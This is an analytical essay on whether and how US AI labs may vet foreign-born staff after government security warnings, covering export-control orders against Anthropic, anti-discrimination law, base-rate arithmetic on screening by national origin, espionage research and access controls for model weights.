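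The dispute began when researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities, according to Spencer Fane. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same flaws. Nobody had accused Anthropic's foreign staff of anything. They lost access because the Commerce Department chose to act through export law, which treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States much like sending it abroad.

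Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that on 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 but not for Fable 5. A Canadian engineer could therefore work with only one of the two models until Lutnick lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. In return, according to a letter that Reuters saw and DW reported, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity. None of these commitments mentions hiring or vetting, but Lutnick kept the option of restoring the restrictions.

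The order may not have been lawful. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department had told companies in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside. But Anthropic had only one evening to respond to the order, and lawsuits take months.

The department also acted without asking the rest of the government. Jeffrey Kessler, its head of export controls, told a House committee in July that private letters of this kind, unlike licence applications, don't need review by the State, Defense and Energy departments, according to S&P Global (2026).

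Some officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees at American labs from the most advanced models, but industry objections kept the idea out of the president's June executive order on AI, according to a report in The Information cited by Just Security. The export order came close to imposing such a bar at Anthropic for about two weeks. That experience might lead a manager to prefer an American citizen for a job on an unreleased model, although there is no public evidence that any lab has changed its hiring for this reason.

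### Can a lab say no?

Formally, a lab can decline the government's help with vetting without losing anything else. The law firm Crowell & Moring describes the partnerships as voluntary. But in the memorandum that covers them, the president also told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" contrary to his AI policies. Those policies cover matters such as a supplier's ability to disable or alter a system that the military relies on. Declining help with vetting doesn't obviously violate them.

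The companies still have reasons to be careful. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that around March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and in effect blacklisted it. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that many saw the memorandum's contract clause as a response to the Pentagon's legal battle. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that by August large technology companies were pitching ideas to the White House so they could keep receiving federal contracts. A company trying to repair its relations with the Pentagon will hesitate to refuse the defence secretary's help.

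The NSA also has two roles. Its director is supposed to offer help with vetting, and under the June executive order also determines which models count as "covered frontier models", according to Horizon. Developers can share these models with the government for up to 30 days before release. Sharing is voluntary too, but Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the arrangement. Although he was talking about model releases rather than staff, a lab's lawyers may doubt that officials will treat a refusal on vetting as entirely separate.

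The FBI's influence is less direct, since it doesn't buy or license models. But it could be investigating a theft from the lab, or the lab itself, while another agency advises on the lab's staff. If officials warn a lab about an engineer and the lab keeps that person on, defence lawyers in a case over a later leak might cite the warning to argue that the lab had not taken the reasonable steps that trade secret law requires.

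A lab can probably turn down a general vetting programme without much trouble, particularly if it has good security and its competitors also refuse. A specific recommendation about a named engineer is much harder to ignore, because the lab would be risking its most valuable secrets without being able to see the intelligence behind the recommendation. So the pressure would probably be greatest after a lab had agreed to take part in the programme.

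### Accepting help without giving up the decision

Feith's strongest argument for partnership is that the labs face states with "capabilities and intelligence that no private company can match". A lab can read its own access logs, but it can't discover that a consultancy in Singapore gets its money from Chinese intelligence. Constantin describes labs hiring former intelligence officers, who know how spies work but don't have current government files. Vetting might also protect foreign researchers if the alternative is excluding them all. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, so a general ban would badly damage the labs.

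The argument for keeping the government at a distance from staffing decisions is that officials would otherwise gain a say over who builds a powerful technology, without having to give reasons. They would make mistakes, as the FBI did with Anming Hu, and those mistakes would be harder to find if the lab never saw the evidence. Fear of blame could also make officials too strict, as it probably did at the Commerce Department in Sherry Chen's case. An administration could use vetting to keep out a researcher who had criticised it. Nothing suggests that this has happened at an AI lab, but outsiders would be unlikely to notice if it had.

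Officials can provide most of the useful help without secretly judging any individual. They can tell every lab which consultancies, institutes and web addresses to watch for, and the labs can check their own records and ask their own employees. For the few people who can copy model weights, a lab might reasonably want more than these warnings. It could insist that officials tell the person about any objection, and that a reviewer with a security clearance examine the evidence and hear the person's reply. The reviewer should be independent of the agency that raised the objection and of any agency that buys the lab's models or decides whether it can release them.

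## What does the law allow an employer to do with a warning about a foreign country?

An AI lab that has just had an FBI briefing on Chinese recruitment may check all its applicants more carefully, but it generally may not turn one away for being Chinese. Federal law bars discrimination based on where a person's family comes from and, for many people, discrimination based on citizenship. California law goes further. Most of these laws make exceptions for certain security or legal requirements, but an FBI briefing is not a law, regulation, executive order or term of a government contract.

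### Four laws against discrimination

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers with at least 15 staff from rejecting, dismissing or disadvantaging someone because of their race or national origin (the country they or their ancestors came from). Under the statute, an applicant has to show only that national origin was "a motivating factor", even if the employer had other reasons. A rule that is the same for everyone can also be unlawful if it screens out far more people of one origin and the employer can't show that it is job-related and necessary for the business. Employers can't use that defence for deliberate discrimination.

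Title VII has two exceptions that a lab might try to use. The first lets an employer select by national origin where this is a "bona fide occupational qualification", meaning that the normal operation of the business reasonably requires it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, reads this exception strictly in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Citizenship requirements* (2014). The second, for national security, applies when a job or entry to the workplace is subject to a security requirement under a federal statute or an executive order and the applicant hasn't met it. An example is a job that needs a security clearance.

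Title VII doesn't forbid citizenship requirements as such. But the EEOC objects to them if they have the purpose or effect of discriminating by national origin, under a guideline that was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in February 2026. A lab that hired Canadians and Indians on visas but no Chinese citizens would struggle to argue that its only concern was citizenship.

Section 1981 gives everyone the same right as white citizens to make contracts, including employment contracts. The Supreme Court has interpreted it to cover ancestry and ethnic characteristics, so an applicant whom a lab rejected for being ethnically Chinese could sue. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, also applies it to discrimination against people for not being American citizens. The statute has no national-security exception and no cap on damages, whereas Title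 VII limits compensatory and punitive damages to $300,000 per person even at the largest companies. However, applicants have to prove more under Section 1981 than under Title VII, because they must show that they would have got the job if not for their race or citizenship status.

The Immigration and Nationality Act, at 8 U.S.C. 1324b, bars employers with at least four staff from using citizenship status against a "protected individual" when hiring or dismissing people. This covers American citizens and nationals, most permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum, but not engineers on H-1B work visas. Permanent residents lose this protection if they don't apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible, which for most of them happens after five years. The law makes an exception for citizenship requirements that an employer needs to comply with a law, regulation, executive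 order or government contract (U.S. Code, 2020). An employer may also prefer a citizen to an equally qualified foreigner without breaking this statute.

California's Fair Employment and Housing Act covers employers with five or more staff. It prohibits discrimination based on ancestry as well as national origin, and based on association with someone of a particular origin, such as a Chinese spouse. Its security exception covers only decisions based on "applicable security regulations" of the United States or California. The act does not cap damages, and applicants have three years to complain to the state, compared with 300 days for a Title VII complaint in California. State rules also forbid discrimination by immigration status unless the employer can show, by clear and convincing evidence, that federal immigration law requires it.

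### When showing someone technology counts as an export

The deemed-export rule treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's country. The Commerce Department applied the rule to Anthropic's foreign staff in June. The department exempts permanent residents because they have settled in the United States, and it exempts refugees and people with asylum by using the immigration statute's list of protected individuals. Employers often say that export rules force them to hire Americans, but under these exemptions they can also share controlled technology with some noncitizens.

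Under the export rules, a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence normally decides which country counts, according to the *Deemed Export FAQs* from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Birthplace doesn't matter, so an engineer born in Shanghai who later became a Canadian citizen would be treated as Canadian. A company needs a licence only if it intends to share controlled technology with a foreign person and would need a licence to send the same technology to that person's country.

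The bureau also states that its regulations do "not regulate employment matters". It gives the example of an Indian engineer who once worked for an organisation on the Entity List, the department's list of foreign bodies that face special export restrictions. An American company may hire that engineer, and needs a licence to share technology with them only if sending that technology to India would require one. But if the engineer is on sabbatical and the listed organisation still employs them, the company needs a licence even for technology that can normally go to India without one. A lab could therefore reasonably ask every foreign applicant whether their last employer still employs them.

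As of early December 2026, the published rules control little of what a lab's researchers do. The Commerce Department's control list no longer has an entry for model weights. The Biden administration added the entry in January 2025, but the department never enforced it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The department formally removed it on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Even while it existed, the entry exempted permanent, regular employees of companies based in approved countries.

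The eCFR's *Regional stability*, an online copy of the export rules as of June 2026, excluded deemed exports from the main licence requirements for advanced AI chips. A Chinese engineer in California could therefore work on a design that the company couldn't send to Shanghai. The November rule amended other parts of the same section, so a lab that designs chips should check that the exclusion is still there. The June text did require a licence to share technology for gate-all-around transistors, a newer type used in the most advanced chips, with a new employee whose most recent citizenship was Chinese. Someone who works on training methods would be unlikely to need that technology.

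The government can also impose an export control by confidential letter, as it did with its June order to Anthropic. Another lab could therefore have received one without outsiders knowing. Lutnick's withdrawal of the Anthropic order explicitly covered deemed exports, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on the order, argues that giving an employee the model's weights probably releases technology, but letting someone type questions to the model probably doesn't, because the user never sees the weights, architecture or source code. If that is right, the department has a stronger case for restricting engineers who handle weights than customers. Mayer Brown points out that foreign staff who develop or maintain AI infrastructure could also need licences on a broad reading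 of the June letter.

### General Motors, SpaceX and enforcement since 2025

General Motors shows how a company can break one law while trying to obey another. Until at least September 2021, its export checks required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport before they could start work. This was unnecessary, since permanent residents don't need export authorisation. For almost two years GM also combined these checks with Form I-9, the form that confirms a new employee may work in the United States. Employees can choose which valid documents to show for that form, but GM demanded particular ones from non-citizens. In April 2023 the company agreed to pay $365,000, retrain staff and accept monitoring, according to the Justice Department. The law firm Pillsbury described the settlement as only the most recent of its kind.

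The Justice Department published guidance for employers on the same day and revised it in March 2024. *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) tells employers not to advertise jobs as open only to citizens because of export rules. It says they should ask for proof of status only from people whose work involves controlled technology, explain why they are asking, and keep those documents separate from I-9 records. A company that asks every foreign-looking applicant for a passport "for export reasons" is not following this guidance.

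In August 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that the company had wrongly limited jobs to citizens and permanent residents (JURIST's *US federal court blocks DOJ proceedings against SpaceX* (2023)). The department also said that SpaceX recruiters had actively discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying. SpaceX denied wrongdoing and sued the government. That November a federal court in Texas froze the department's case because the administrative judges who hear such complaints might be unconstitutional. In February 2025 the department asked the court to lift the freeze so that it could drop the case with prejudice, which prevents it from bringing the same charges again (Axios' *DOJ moves to drop discrimination suit against Musk's SpaceX* (2025)). The case was over by 3 March, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Suit Over Alleged SpaceX Immigrant Hiring Bias Dropped*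 (2025), and no court had decided whether SpaceX discriminated.

Musk was advising President Trump at the time, so the withdrawal could look like a favour. It also fitted a wider change in priorities. In February 2025 the EEOC's acting chair, Andrea Lucas, promised to pursue employers that preferred foreign workers to Americans, and the Justice Department revived a similar programme that year. In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to cases about neutral rules that affect groups unequally. A lab that quietly rejected Chinese applicants therefore faced less risk of federal enforcement than one that favoured visa holders. By early December 2026, no federal agency appeared to have brought a public case against an AI lab for turning away Chinese applicants.

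But the statutes have not changed, and applicants can sue without the government's support. Under Section 1981, a rejected applicant in California generally has two years to sue and a dismissed employee has four, so a lab that dismisses someone unlawfully in 2026 could still face a claim under the next president.

### Three applicants after a briefing

Suppose a San Francisco lab is hiring for its training-methods team. The job involves no classified work, no government contract restricts it, and the lab has received no export letter. The day after an FBI briefing about Chinese recruitment, the lab considers three well-qualified candidates. One is an American citizen born in Chengdu, another is a Chinese citizen who got a green card two years ago, and the third is a Chinese citizen who works for another company on an H-1B visa.

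| Because of the briefing, may the lab... | US citizen born in China | Chinese citizen with permanent residence | Chinese citizen on a work visa |
|---|---|---|---|
| refuse? | No | No | No |
| ask extra questions? | Only those it asks everyone for this job | Only those it asks everyone for this job | The same, plus questions about visa sponsorship and any export licence |
| limit access? | Only under rules for the whole team | Only under rules for the whole team | The same, unless the technology needs a licence |
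| delay? | No | No | Only for visa or export paperwork |

A U.S. citizen born in Chengdu has the same rights as one born in Ohio. A recruiter may worry that Chinese officials could pressure an applicant's parents, but asking only Chinese-born applicants about their parents is national origin discrimination. Asking all applicants where their relatives live is legally safer, but the question still disadvantages immigrants more than others, so the lab would have to justify it. The lab could more easily defend asking all applicants whether they, or anyone close to them, work for or take money from a foreign government.

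The permanent resident is also protected against citizenship discrimination. If the same person had held a green card for seven years without applying for citizenship, the immigration statute would no longer protect them, but the other three laws would. The immigration statute would let the lab prefer the citizen if the two candidates were equally qualified. Candidates rarely are, and a lab that suddenly began to rate them as equal after an FBI briefing would look as if it were inventing a reason to choose the citizen.

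The lab may ask the visa holder whether they will need sponsorship. Many American companies don't sponsor visas, but a blanket refusal is riskier in California because of the state's rule on immigration status and the Ninth Circuit's view of alienage. If the lab sponsors engineers from other countries, it can't turn down this one for being Chinese. Visa paperwork is a weak excuse for a long delay, because an H-1B holder can usually start as soon as the new employer files a petition.

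The lab might hire all three and then keep them away from its unreleased model. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis*, a 2024 case about a police transfer, the Supreme Court decided that an employee challenging such a decision has to show some harm, but it doesn't have to be significant. Being kept off the lab's most important project would probably count as harm. But the lab could lawfully give every new employee limited access for six months, or limit the copying of weights to five people on the team, chosen by what their work requires.

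The answers would change if the job moved to a classified project. The citizen could apply for a clearance, while the other two would generally be ineligible, and the lab could reject them for that job. The lab would still need to show that the job really required a clearance.

### Could the briefing still serve as a defence?

The closest precedent on Title VII's security exception is the Fifth Circuit's *Toy v. Holder* (2013). Bobbi-Anne Toy was a contract analyst at an FBI office. A supervisor withdrew her access to the building, her employer dismissed her, and she sued for sex discrimination. The court read "security program" broadly, to include any set of national security regulations, but held that a specific statute or executive order must require or implement them. It ruled for the government because executive orders on contractors and classified information covered her building.

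An FBI briefing isn't based on any such order. A lab would probably struggle to argue that the president's June memorandum on AI created a security programme by offering companies help with vetting, because the help is voluntary and the exception needs a requirement that the applicant has failed to meet. *Toy* also isn't binding in California, where a court might interpret the exception more narrowly.

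The judges in *Toy* also distinguished clearance decisions, which courts can't normally review, from ordinary security concerns. They cited a ruling that courts may examine the conduct of FBI employees who merely report a concern about a colleague. A general warning to a private company is even less likely than such a report to prevent courts from reviewing a decision.

Claiming that the job requires someone who is not Chinese wouldn't help the lab either. The lab would have to prove that this requirement is reasonably necessary for it to operate, which would be hard to do because it probably employs many Chinese researchers.

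The lab could still use the briefing as evidence. If agents named a sham consultancy and an applicant had worked for it without disclosing the work, the lab could reject that person for this reason, provided it would reject anyone else for the same reason. If the lab asked every applicant about foreign government contracts and the question disproportionately excluded Chinese applicants, the briefing might help the lab show that the question was necessary. An applicant could still win by proposing an equally effective check with less unequal results, if the lab refused to adopt it.

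But the briefing could just as easily hurt the lab. If the lab had hired several Chinese applicants the month before a briefing about Chinese spies, then rejected four in the week after it, the date of the briefing would be some of the best evidence against the lab.

### What a rejected applicant could prove

Hossein Zeinali's case gives an example of good evidence against an employer. Zeinali, an engineer of Iranian descent, lost his job at the defence contractor Raytheon after the government denied him a clearance. He challenged Raytheon's decision rather than the government's, arguing that the company didn't really require a clearance because it had kept at least two non-Iranian engineers without one. Courthouse News reported that both had lost their clearances, one for national-security reasons, and stayed for at least four more years. In *Zeinali v. Raytheon Company* (2011), the Ninth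 Circuit let his claim under California law continue, so Raytheon had to explain its own choice despite the secrecy around the government's decision.

A rejected applicant at an AI lab would need similar evidence, such as the lab's hiring of someone less qualified, a recruiter's message about "the China issue", or figures showing that Chinese applicants failed at one stage soon after a briefing. Title VII allows the applicant to win even if the lab also had other reasons. But if the lab proves that it would have rejected the applicant anyway, the applicant gets no damages under Title VII.

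Zeinali knew who had kept their jobs because he had worked with them. An outside applicant usually has only a rejection email. Top labs reject most applicants, so the rejection looks normal, and the applicant probably won't know that the FBI visited the lab. In a lawsuit, the applicant's lawyers could demand the lab's records, but they need some facts before they can sue, and the government may resist releasing anything about the briefing.

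Many people who suspect discrimination also have good reasons not to pursue it. A visa holder who has just lost a job must quickly find another sponsor and has little time for a lawsuit. A complaint under the immigration statute is due within 180 days, often before the applicant has learned anything about the decision. Dismissed employees may have agreed to private arbitration, which leaves little public record. A strong AI engineer may find another job within weeks, so the lost pay may be too small to attract a lawyer who works for a share of the damages.

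## Does screening staff by national origin catch spies, and what does it cost?

If most spies come from one country, checking only the staff from that country would make each alarm more likely to be correct. Even then, more than nine in ten alarms would probably be about innocent people. A California lab generally couldn't lawfully screen staff this way, but its managers may still wonder whether the law makes the lab less safe.

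### An invented lab with five spies

Suppose a lab has 5,000 staff, five of whom are spies. A thousand of the staff, including four of the spies, come from the country named in the FBI's latest warning. The lab has a check, perhaps a review of finances, travel and computer logs, that catches 90% of spies and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. These numbers are hypothetical.

If the lab checks everyone, it can expect to catch 4.5 spies and flag about 250 innocent people. Innocent staff outnumber spies by 999 to one, so even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than true ones. Statisticians call the share of spies before any check the base rate. The fractions below are averages over many such labs.

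| Who the lab checks | Spies caught | Innocent people flagged | Alarms that are correct | Spies missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 staff | 4.5 | 250 | 1.8% | 0.5 |
| Only the 1,000, if four spies are among them | 3.6 | 50 | 6.7% | 1.4 |
| Only the 1,000, if two spies are among them | 1.8 | 50 | 3.5% | 3.2 |
| Only the 1,000, if no spies are among them | 0 | 50 | 0% | 5 |

With four spies in the group, checking by origin looks attractive because investigators clear about 14 innocent people for each spy they catch, compared with about 56 if they check everyone. Extending the check to the other 4,000 employees would add about 200 false alarms and catch, on average, less than one more spy. A small security team might well consider that a poor use of its time.

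But the advantage depends on four of the five spies coming from one country, and no lab knows whether this is true of its own staff. If only two do, the lab misses more spies than it catches. If only one does, the group has the same share of spies as the rest of the staff, so screening by origin works no better than picking staff at random.

A foreign intelligence service that learned of the rule could make the assumption false by recruiting among the other 4,000. The service would probably learn of the rule quickly, since a thousand employees would notice that only they had to hand over their bank statements. The lab might not notice this change in recruiting for years, because it would find spies only in the group it checked, and each one would seem to confirm that the rule worked.

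The rule also puts all the false alarms on one group. An innocent employee from the suspect country has a 5% chance of being flagged, while an innocent colleague from anywhere else has none. If the lab repeated the check every year and its errors were random, it would flag about 23% of the innocent people in the group at least once in five years. Real errors would more likely affect the same people each year, because the same cousin or bank transfer would raise suspicion again.

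Odds make it easier to compare the value of origin with that of a good check. Before any check, the odds that an employee is a spy are 5 to 4,995. A piece of evidence multiplies those odds by how much more common it is among spies than among innocent people. Four-fifths of the spies come from the suspect country, compared with about a fifth of the innocent staff, so origin multiplies the odds by four. The check flags 90% of spies and 5% of innocent staff, so being flagged multiplies the odds by 18.

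If the lab could cut the check's false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5%, an alarm would multiply the odds that someone is a spy by 180. Checking all 5,000 people would then catch 4.5 spies with about 25 false alarms, so 15% of the alarms would be correct. That is more than twice the best share from checking by origin, and the lab wouldn't have to single anyone out.

### Who has spied, and why

Past cases offer some evidence that origin matters. In 2021 Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours immigration, counted 1,485 people who had spied or committed related crimes in the United States between 1990 and 2019. Of these, 890 were born abroad and 583 in the United States. Foreign-born people were about six times as likely as US-born people to be on the list. If the same ratio held in the invented lab, about three of the five spies would come from the suspect country,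 and about 5% of the alarms about staff from that country would be correct.

Three facts weigh against taking the ratio that far. Nowrasteh compared everyone born abroad with everyone born in the United States, not Chinese engineers with their colleagues. His list includes only people who were caught, so it partly reflects where investigators looked. And nearly 40% of the people on it were born in the United States, so a check on foreign-born staff would have missed them all.

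China also recruits Americans who have no family connection to it. Korbein Schultz, an Army intelligence analyst from Texas, sold dozens of sensitive military documents for about $42,000 to a client who had approached him through a freelance work site. A judge sentenced him to seven years in prison in 2025. In the CSIS survey of Chinese-linked espionage, about a quarter of the people whose role and motive were known were neither Chinese officials nor private Chinese citizens.

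Research on spies' motives comes mostly from cases involving government secrets. In a 2008 study for the Defense Department, Katherine Herbig examined 173 Americans involved in espionage since 1947. During the Cold War, money was the usual motive. Offenders since 1990 were more likely to be naturalised citizens with ties abroad and to act out of divided loyalties. Of this later group, about two-thirds volunteered and 80% received no payment.

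The findings about foreign ties support asking a lab's employees about them. But someone who volunteers to spy may also be motivated by debts, a grudge against a manager or a wish to feel important, and an employee from any country can have these motives. Money is probably a stronger motive at an AI lab than it was in Herbig's later cases, because an employee can build a start-up on a stolen training method, as Linwei Ding apparently hoped to do.

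### Pressure on relatives

The best argument for paying attention to family ties is that even loyal employees can be coerced through their relatives. An engineer who wants nothing to do with the Chinese government may still give in if an official hints that her parents could lose their pension or her brother his passport, and her employer couldn't predict that from her work record.

The Chinese state has the power to do this. A 2017 law requires its citizens and organisations to support intelligence work, and officials have used relatives as leverage for other purposes. In 2023 a Brooklyn jury convicted three men for their roles in a campaign to make a former Chinese official in New Jersey return to China. The organisers had flown his elderly father from China to deliver a threat against the family.

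The American government considers family ties when deciding whether to grant a security clearance. Under its guidelines, officials treat close relatives abroad as a possible source of pressure, but also consider which country is involved, how close the relationship is and how deep the applicant's ties to the United States are. They can therefore reach different decisions about two applicants born in Shanghai.

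Coercion rarely appears as the motive in studies of known spies. That is probably good evidence that few of them were coerced, because a defendant who had spied to protect her parents would have a strong reason to tell the judge before sentencing. Some may have stayed silent because the foreign government could still harm their parents. Investigators may also be less likely to catch coerced spies than greedy ones, who tend to spend the money or boast.

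Even if coercion is more common than the cases suggest, a lab may make it easier by counting relatives in China against employees. An engineer who expects to lose her project if she mentions that police visited her parents will keep the visit to herself, which is what the officer pressuring her needs. The American government created a similar problem when it refused clearances to gay people for decades, partly because a foreign service might blackmail them. The policy gave them a strong reason to hide their sexuality, which made them easier to blackmail.

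Family pressure is harder to end than that kind of blackmail, because the engineer's parents are still in China after she reports it. The lab can still act, but only if she trusts it enough to tell it about the threat. It can then call the FBI and, with her agreement, move her away from its most sensitive files for a while on the same pay.

### How many people a rule about China would affect

National origin is less useful for identifying spies when the suspect group is larger, and the group of people from China in American AI research is very large. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026) traced the careers of more than 10,000 researchers with papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the most selective in the field, and found that 57% had earned their first degree in China and 13% in the United States.

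Many of these people work in China. Among the researchers working in the United States, the share with first degrees from Chinese universities rose by four percentage points between 2022 and 2025. MacroPolo, the think tank that ran earlier editions of the study, put the 2022 share at 38%, so the 2025 share was probably a little over 40%.

Staff at the AI labs may differ from conference authors, since the labs now publish much less of their work. 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), which relays a Washington Post essay along with other reporting, says that half the people on a leaked list of the first members of Meta's superintelligence lab came from China. It also cites The Economist's finding that 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a count of degrees leaves out people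 who moved to America as teenagers.

Suppose the hypothetical lab had 2,000 staff from the suspect country instead of 1,000, still including four spies. Checking only that group would produce about 100 false alarms, and the share of alarms that were correct would fall from 6.7% to 3.5%. A lab with a team like Meta's original one would be investigating half of its researchers.

Chinese researchers who feel unwelcome at an American lab can also find comparable work at home more easily than in 2022. Although the United States gained 2,145 researchers on balance in the Carnegie Endowment's sample and China lost 1,729, the share of Chinese-educated researchers who work in China rose from 57% in 2022 to 69% in 2025. The study attributes this rise to a booming Chinese job market and tighter American visa rules, neither of which has much to do with vetting at the labs.

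Averages also don't show how much a single person can contribute. Kaiming He was working at Microsoft's research lab in Beijing when he and his colleagues found a way to train much deeper neural networks. 凤凰网 reports that the journal Nature ranks their paper as the most cited of this century. He now works at MIT and Google DeepMind.

### Fear among scientists

The best-known evidence on how Chinese scientists react to suspicion comes from universities. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022; published in a journal in 2023) analysed an online survey of 1,304 Chinese-origin faculty members at American universities. The survey ran from December 2021 to March 2022, and the China Initiative ended while it was still open.

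Of those who answered, 72% didn't feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. Among people who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. Of those, 84% said they feared legal trouble if they made a mistake on a form. Yet 89% of all respondents wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

These percentages are probably too high for Chinese-origin faculty as a whole. The survey went out through the Asian American Scholar Forum, which campaigned against the China Initiative, and through professional and alumni associations. People who felt the programme had harmed them were more likely to reply, and respondents knew what the survey was for. Xie and colleagues acknowledge both problems but add that two similar surveys had similar results.

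The respondents were reacting to more than prosecutors. When they explained why they felt unsafe, 67% mentioned government investigations and 65% mentioned anti-Asian violence, which had become a national issue during the pandemic. In the past year, 83% of them had been insulted outside work.

It is also much easier to think about leaving than to leave. According to SCCEI, a Stanford University centre that studies China's economy, the published version of the study found that departures of China-born scientists rose by 75% after the China Initiative began, with two-thirds going to China. Departures had already been rising for years before that. An earlier draft of the study, which used surnames and the addresses on scientists' papers to count moves to China alone, found 715 in 2015, 1,062 in 2018 and 1,490 in 2021. Moves grew by 49% in the three years before the programme could have had much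 effect and by 40% in the three years after, so the draft's totals don't show a faster rate of increase.

*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) measured how scientists' output changed after 2018, the year the NIH letters began. It compared 35,140 life scientists in the United States who had written papers with someone in China between 2010 and 2014 to 78,086 who had written papers with people in other foreign countries but not in China. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general cut in budgets, does not affect the comparison.

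The scientists with Chinese co-authors published about 2% fewer biomedical papers than if they had kept pace with the others, and citations to their papers fell by about 10%. Citations may have fallen because the work got worse or because other people became wary of citing it, and the data don't show which. The gap appeared in 2019, before the pandemic, although Chinese pandemic rules may later have hurt these scientists more than the others.

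For an AI lab, how widely the effect spread is more relevant than how large it was. NIH had investigated 214 scientists by mid-2021, fewer than one for every 160 people in the affected group, yet the decline appeared at most of the institutions Jia and colleagues could examine. Non-Asian scientists with Chinese co-authors lost about as many citations as Asian ones, although Asian scientists lost more on NIH-funded work. In 12 interviews with scientists, two said they had lost their NIH funding for several years, but others said they no longer started projects with people in China, who had supplied them with equipment, students and ideas.

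Fewer Chinese students may also be entering the American universities where the labs recruit. Chemistry World's *US–China tensions appear to be damaging countries’ science, analysis finds* describes an economics paper that found ethnically Chinese graduate students had become 16% less likely to attend American PhD programmes. A warning can therefore leave a lab with fewer applicants years later.

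None of this evidence comes from AI companies, where engineers earn far more than these scientists and don't have to worry about grant forms. But a lab's staff would quickly hear about an investigation of a colleague, and could easily react as the scientists did.

Managers may also change their judgments without any rule requiring it. In *Geopolitics in the Evaluation of International Scientific Collaboration*, Furnas, Jia and colleagues (2026) showed American policymakers and scientists research proposals that were identical except for the country of a key collaborator. Both groups were less willing to give a proposal unconditional support if the collaborator was in China rather than Germany, and Asian scientists reacted much as others did. Some of that caution may be reasonable, since the two governments differ. A hiring manager who has just attended an FBI briefing could apply the same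 caution when reviewing résumés.

### Yao Shunyu leaves Anthropic

Yao Shunyu's resignation from Anthropic is the clearest public case of a lab losing a Chinese researcher over its attitude to China, and it appears to have had nothing to do with vetting. Yao, a physicist, joined Anthropic in October 2024 and worked on its Claude models. He resigned in September 2025 and went to Google DeepMind.

In *My infant year as an AI researcher*, Yao (2025) wrote that Anthropic's "anti-china statements" were about 40% of his reason for leaving the company. He objected especially to a recent announcement that called China an "adversarial nation". Anthropic had just barred companies under Chinese control from using its products. Yao thought most of his colleagues would disagree with the phrase, but he saw no way to stay. The other 60% involved internal matters that he said he couldn't disclose.

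He doesn't mention the FBI, background checks or suspicion from colleagues, so his departure is evidence only about a company's public language. His move did little harm to the United States, because he joined another AI lab with offices in California. But Anthropic lost someone who had worked on several generations of its models, and he took his general skill and experience to a direct competitor. A lab that worries about losing secrets to departing staff should count such a loss as a security problem too.

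Another AI researcher called Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent, the Chinese technology company, at about the same time. The last character of their names differs in Chinese, but the names are spelled the same in English and both men studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing, so someone checking names could easily confuse them.

### Rules about access and conduct

A lab can instead decide whom to check based on what people could take and what they do. Feith recommended roughly this to Congress, but said security should also protect civil liberties.

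Suppose 200 people in the invented lab can reach the model weights or the most valuable training methods, and two of the five spies are among them because a foreign service prefers people with access. Checking only those 200 would catch 1.8 spies on average and flag about 10 innocent people, so about 15% of the alarms would be correct. These numbers are as arbitrary as the earlier ones. If the spies were scattered at random, under 2% of the alarms would be correct. But the lab would still be checking the people who could do the most damage, and an investigator could handle ten false alarms carefully.

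A two-person rule for model weights forces a lone thief to recruit or deceive a colleague, and either is risky. But the rule works only if the colleague checks each request, and one who gets 30 a day will soon approve them without reading. People also do each other favours, as when someone at Google scanned Ding's badge for him while he was in China.

Limits on copying speed slow a theft even if nobody is paying attention at first. At one megabyte per second, copying a two-terabyte model out of the lab would take about 23 days. But the limit annoys engineers who have to move large files for good reasons, so the lab needs a quick way to grant exceptions, and a thief will try to use it.

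Disclosure rules require everyone in a sensitive job to list outside work, companies they own, and money or contracts from foreign organisations. Ding would have had to declare his start-up or lie about it, and a lie would have given Google grounds to act without proving he was a spy or a thief. In the survey of Chinese-origin faculty, so many feared a mistake on a form more than anything else, which suggests how such a rule can go wrong. A lab should probably say exactly what it wants to know, give examples, and let people correct old answers without punishment.

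Applying the same checks to everyone in a role also makes it harder for a foreign intelligence service to choose whom to recruit. It can't avoid the checks by recruiting an engineer from Ohio, who needs the same approvals and fills in the same form as everyone else in the role.

These rules would not stop all theft. A researcher could still remember a training method and describe it to someone outside the lab. Controls on files would not have found the recorder that prosecutors say Abdulrahman Alfozan hid in a meeting room at OpenAI. An engineer under pressure from officials at home may show no warning signs before first copying files, and by then the lab may have lost what it most wanted to protect.

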